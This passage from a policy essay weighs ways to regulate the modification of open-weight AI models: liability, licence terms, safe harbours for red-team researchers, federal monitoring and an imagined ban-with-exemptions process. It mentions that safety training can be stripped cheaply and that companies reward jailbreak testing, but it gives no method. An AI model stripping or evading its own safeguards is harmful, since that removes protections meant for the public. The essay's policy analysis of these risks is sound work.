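Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need some rules that require original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They also warn that such rules could make developers too restrictive, and could leave a regulator unable to step in when the developer's precautions fail. The worry about restrictiveness is more serious because none of the defences in TamperBench withstood every attack while leaving the model useful. A strict duty to make safeguards permanent would therefore in practice forbid developers from releasing weights.

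Liability law could instead make whoever caused the harm pay for it. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat a business that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. A hospital supplier would therefore have reason to test an altered model before selling it. Liability works much less well against anonymous modifiers, because a victim must find out which model caused the injury and who altered it, and that person may be unable to pay.

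### Licence terms

Developers already use licences to set what people may do with released weights. Many choose standard software licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which put almost no limits on modification. Others add restrictions, as Meta does in its Llama licences, which forbid a list of harmful uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

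European law gives developers a reason to keep their licences permissive. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission says that, to qualify, a model's licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute it without paying. Research-only licences don't qualify, nor do licences with a user limit like Llama's. The Commission does allow proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses.

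Under these guidelines, a developer could probably forbid people to use its model for making weapons and still qualify for the exemption. It is less clear that the developer could forbid them to remove the model's refusals, because the Commission describes modification as a right to alter the model without payment "or other restrictions". A developer may therefore lose its open-source status by including the term that would best protect safety training. Developers of the most dangerous models would lose nothing by including it, since the exemption doesn't cover them.

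There is still little sign that developers enforce the restrictions in their licences. Henderson and Lemley noted the lack of lawsuits in 2024, and since then no developer appears to have sued anyone for removing safety training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that as people build on one another's models, the licences tend to become more permissive, often in violation of the original terms. If people drop a licence's conditions when they pass a model on, the next user may never learn about them.

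Developers may enforce commercial terms more vigorously than other licence terms, because they lose money when customers ignore them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, noted that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer has no similar financial reason to pursue a hobbyist who removed a model's refusals. Someone harmed by a modified model cannot enforce the licence either, because they are not a party to it.

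### Promises to researchers

A safe harbour deals with a narrower problem, the legal risk to people who test models. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer two kinds. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who tested its systems in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing faults. Under the technical one, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts, because researchers who are protected from lawsuits still can't test a service without access to it. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualified, or researchers could appeal a suspension to someone outside the company.

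Companies have since adopted parts of this. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering rewards to invited researchers who could get past its safeguards. That protects the researchers it invites, but the company still chooses who tests its model, a practice the academics had objected to. In January 2026 HackerOne, which had supported the 2024 petition for AI research, published a standard promise for companies. Those that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Researchers still have no protection from companies that don't adopt it.

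The government can make similar promises about prosecution. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Its definition of such research closely follows the one in the copyright exemption. Researchers won that definition through petitions, and it now helps protect them in another area of law without a petition.

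The policy covers security flaws but not bias or other harmful outputs. It does not bind state prosecutors or private companies, and the department can withdraw it at any time.

These promises matter little to someone who has already downloaded the weights, because she has no account to lose. Her main legal risk is the licence, and developers could remove that risk by promising not to enforce licence terms against good-faith researchers. A safe harbour would become far more important if Congress banned safety removal. Congress could then include a permanent research exception in the ban, as it did for encryption research in 1998, so the laboratory from the invented petitions wouldn't need to petition.

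### Watching without restricting

In July 2024 NTIA advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks and benefits, compare it with indicators set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

Later federal policy has kept the freedom but built little of the monitoring. A January 2025 export rule limited where companies could send the weights of advanced models but exempted open-weight ones, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason for the exemption: nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. In May 2025, the Commerce Department abandoned the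 rule, which the Harvard Law Review describes as rescinded and Tech Policy Press as unenforced.

In August 2026 the White House told leading AI companies how it would test powerful models before release. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the voluntary tests would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the administration had no plans to publish the testing framework. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

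If the aim is safety, open-weight models are the wrong ones to exempt, because testing before release matters more when the developer can't recall the weights if somebody later finds a fault. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, since the administration wants American companies to offer alternatives to cheap Chinese models and doesn't want to slow those companies down. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

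By November officials were considering a disclosure rule. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026) reported that companies might have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. The plan was meant to discourage such use without a new restriction, and it was unclear how much support it had. The rule would also give the government information it lacks. The House committees found much use of Chinese models hard to track, because people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

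The same House report estimates that stripping the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) costs a few thousand dollars in computing. This alarmed the committees, but they mainly recommended building American alternatives, finding out which models companies are running, sharing information about threats and punishing the copying of American models. Businesses are pressing Congress to keep open weights available. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance argued that companies across the economy benefit from these models' lower cost (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

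### Side by side

The first row below describes the imaginary act modelled on section 1201. The other rows describe rules, promises or recommendations that already exist.

| Approach | Default rule | Who must act first | Speed | Red-teaming | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption process | Weakening safeguards is banned | The person who wants to modify | About fourteen months per petition | Needs an exemption | An exemption can lapse, but copies remain |
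| EU one-third rule | Modification is free below the threshold | The modifier, by estimating computing use | Immediate | Private research is probably outside it | The Commission can fine providers and restrict access |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Release is free if developers disclose | The original developer | Before each major release | No special protection | Developers report serious incidents |
| Licences | Whatever the developer permits | The developer, by enforcing its terms | Immediate on paper, slow in court | Depends on the licence | Terms often disappear as copies spread |
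| Safe harbours | Good-faith testing goes unpunished | The company or prosecutor, by promising | Immediate once promised | Protected, with conditions | Little effect |
| Monitoring | Modification is free | The government, by gathering evidence | No deadline | Free, and a source of evidence | The government can warn users or propose rules |

Of these approaches, only the exemption process makes someone with a harmless project wait for official permission. It is also the only one that requires the government to answer a specific question about modification by a set date. Under the others, officials can go for years without deciding whether removing a model's safeguards is dangerous enough to restrict.

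No approach in the table recovers copies of a model that have already been released. The state laws and the EU's duties on original providers at least apply before release, while the developer can still change its mind. But they put most of the work on large companies and include little about the thousands of people who alter models afterwards.

### Adding parts of the exemption process

Four features of the copyright process could work without a default ban: a public record, reasons for each decision, review at fixed intervals and the right to challenge a decision in court. Some of the alternatives already have one or two of these features. SB 53, for example, requires a California agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines but has set no date. The White House's framework for testing models has the fewest, since the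 public can't read it.

Scheduled reviews would improve the EU's one-third rule. Every three years, for example, anyone could file evidence that the threshold misses dangerous modifications, and the Commission would have to publish a reply. A researcher could submit the calculation about the imaginary model with 8 billion parameters. The Commission might still keep the threshold, but it would have to explain why a change that uses a millionth of the computing needed to reach it doesn't matter, or which other rule covers that change.

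Congress could go further and build a new process around monitoring. People would stay free to modify models. An agency would keep a public file where researchers, companies and victims' groups could submit evidence about particular kinds of modification. Each year it would publish its conclusions, and have to respond to any serious evidence it rejected. If it found that one kind of modification was causing harm that existing laws didn't prevent, it could propose a narrow restriction and take comments. The restriction would expire after three years unless the agency justified it again.

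This reverses the burden in section 1201, where permissions expire but the ban is permanent. If a child protection charity showed that people were building image generators specifically to produce abuse material, the agency could restrict the distribution of those generators without restricting text models or ordinary fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues mention a similarly narrow British bill, which would make it a crime to optimise an AI model for creating such material.

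American courts generally review an agency's action only when it is final and has legal consequences. A restriction would qualify, but a yearly report that only described risks might not. Congress would have to provide separately for challenges to a refusal to act, or victims' groups could lose every year with no appeal. The statute should also name the courts that would hear challenges and the standard of review. Manufacturers and the Library of Congress spent more than two years arguing over whether courts could review the medical repair exemption.

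The strongest reason to prefer this mixture is that it suits the present evidence. Researchers know that people can strip safeguards cheaply, but they don't know how much crime this adds for text models. A ban would restrict everyone who modifies a model despite that uncertainty. Under the mixture, researchers could make the missing comparison between an ordinary model and its stripped version without asking for an exemption. The agency's written answers would be useful even when it imposed no restriction, much as the reasoning in the 2024 refusal was useful to AI researchers.

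It would probably also be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban with exceptions, because people wouldn't need approval before publishing weights. A court could still strike down a particular restriction, but by then the government would have a record of actual harm to support it.

One serious objection is that the agency would often act too late. It would learn that an altered virology model was dangerous only after people had copied it, and perhaps used it. Waiting for evidence of harm is a poor way to deal with a possible epidemic, though it is reasonable when the harm is spam or insults.

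The agency might also receive little evidence. Copyright's ban gives people a strong reason to file evidence, yet the ninth rulemaking drew only about 50 submissions in its comment rounds. A hospital that is free to fine-tune has no reason to spend weeks documenting the benefits, and developers have even less reason to volunteer tests that make their models look unsafe. Most filings could come from trade associations and campaigners, which is roughly what critics say happens in the copyright rulemakings. Congress could help by paying for independent studies and requiring large developers to submit their test results.

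An agency with no ban to administer may also never decide anything. It could respond to every warning by promising more study, and a yearly report would make it look diligent. The copyright process at least ends in a rule. A deadline for answering petitions would help if petitioners could go to court when the agency missed it.

Congress could meet the objection about delay by treating the most dangerous abilities differently. Before releasing the weights of a model close to a published threshold for biological or hacking ability, a developer would have to test the model by fine-tuning it for harm, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, and give the results to the agency. The agency would have a short, fixed period to object and have to publish its reasons as far as security allowed. All other models would still only be monitored. Licensing even these few releases would bring back some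 of the free speech problem, but it would leave people who modify models free to work.

The developers most likely to cross such a threshold with open weights are Chinese, and an American law could not make them wait. CAISI could test their models on the day of release and publish a warning within weeks, but by then people would have downloaded them many thousands of times.
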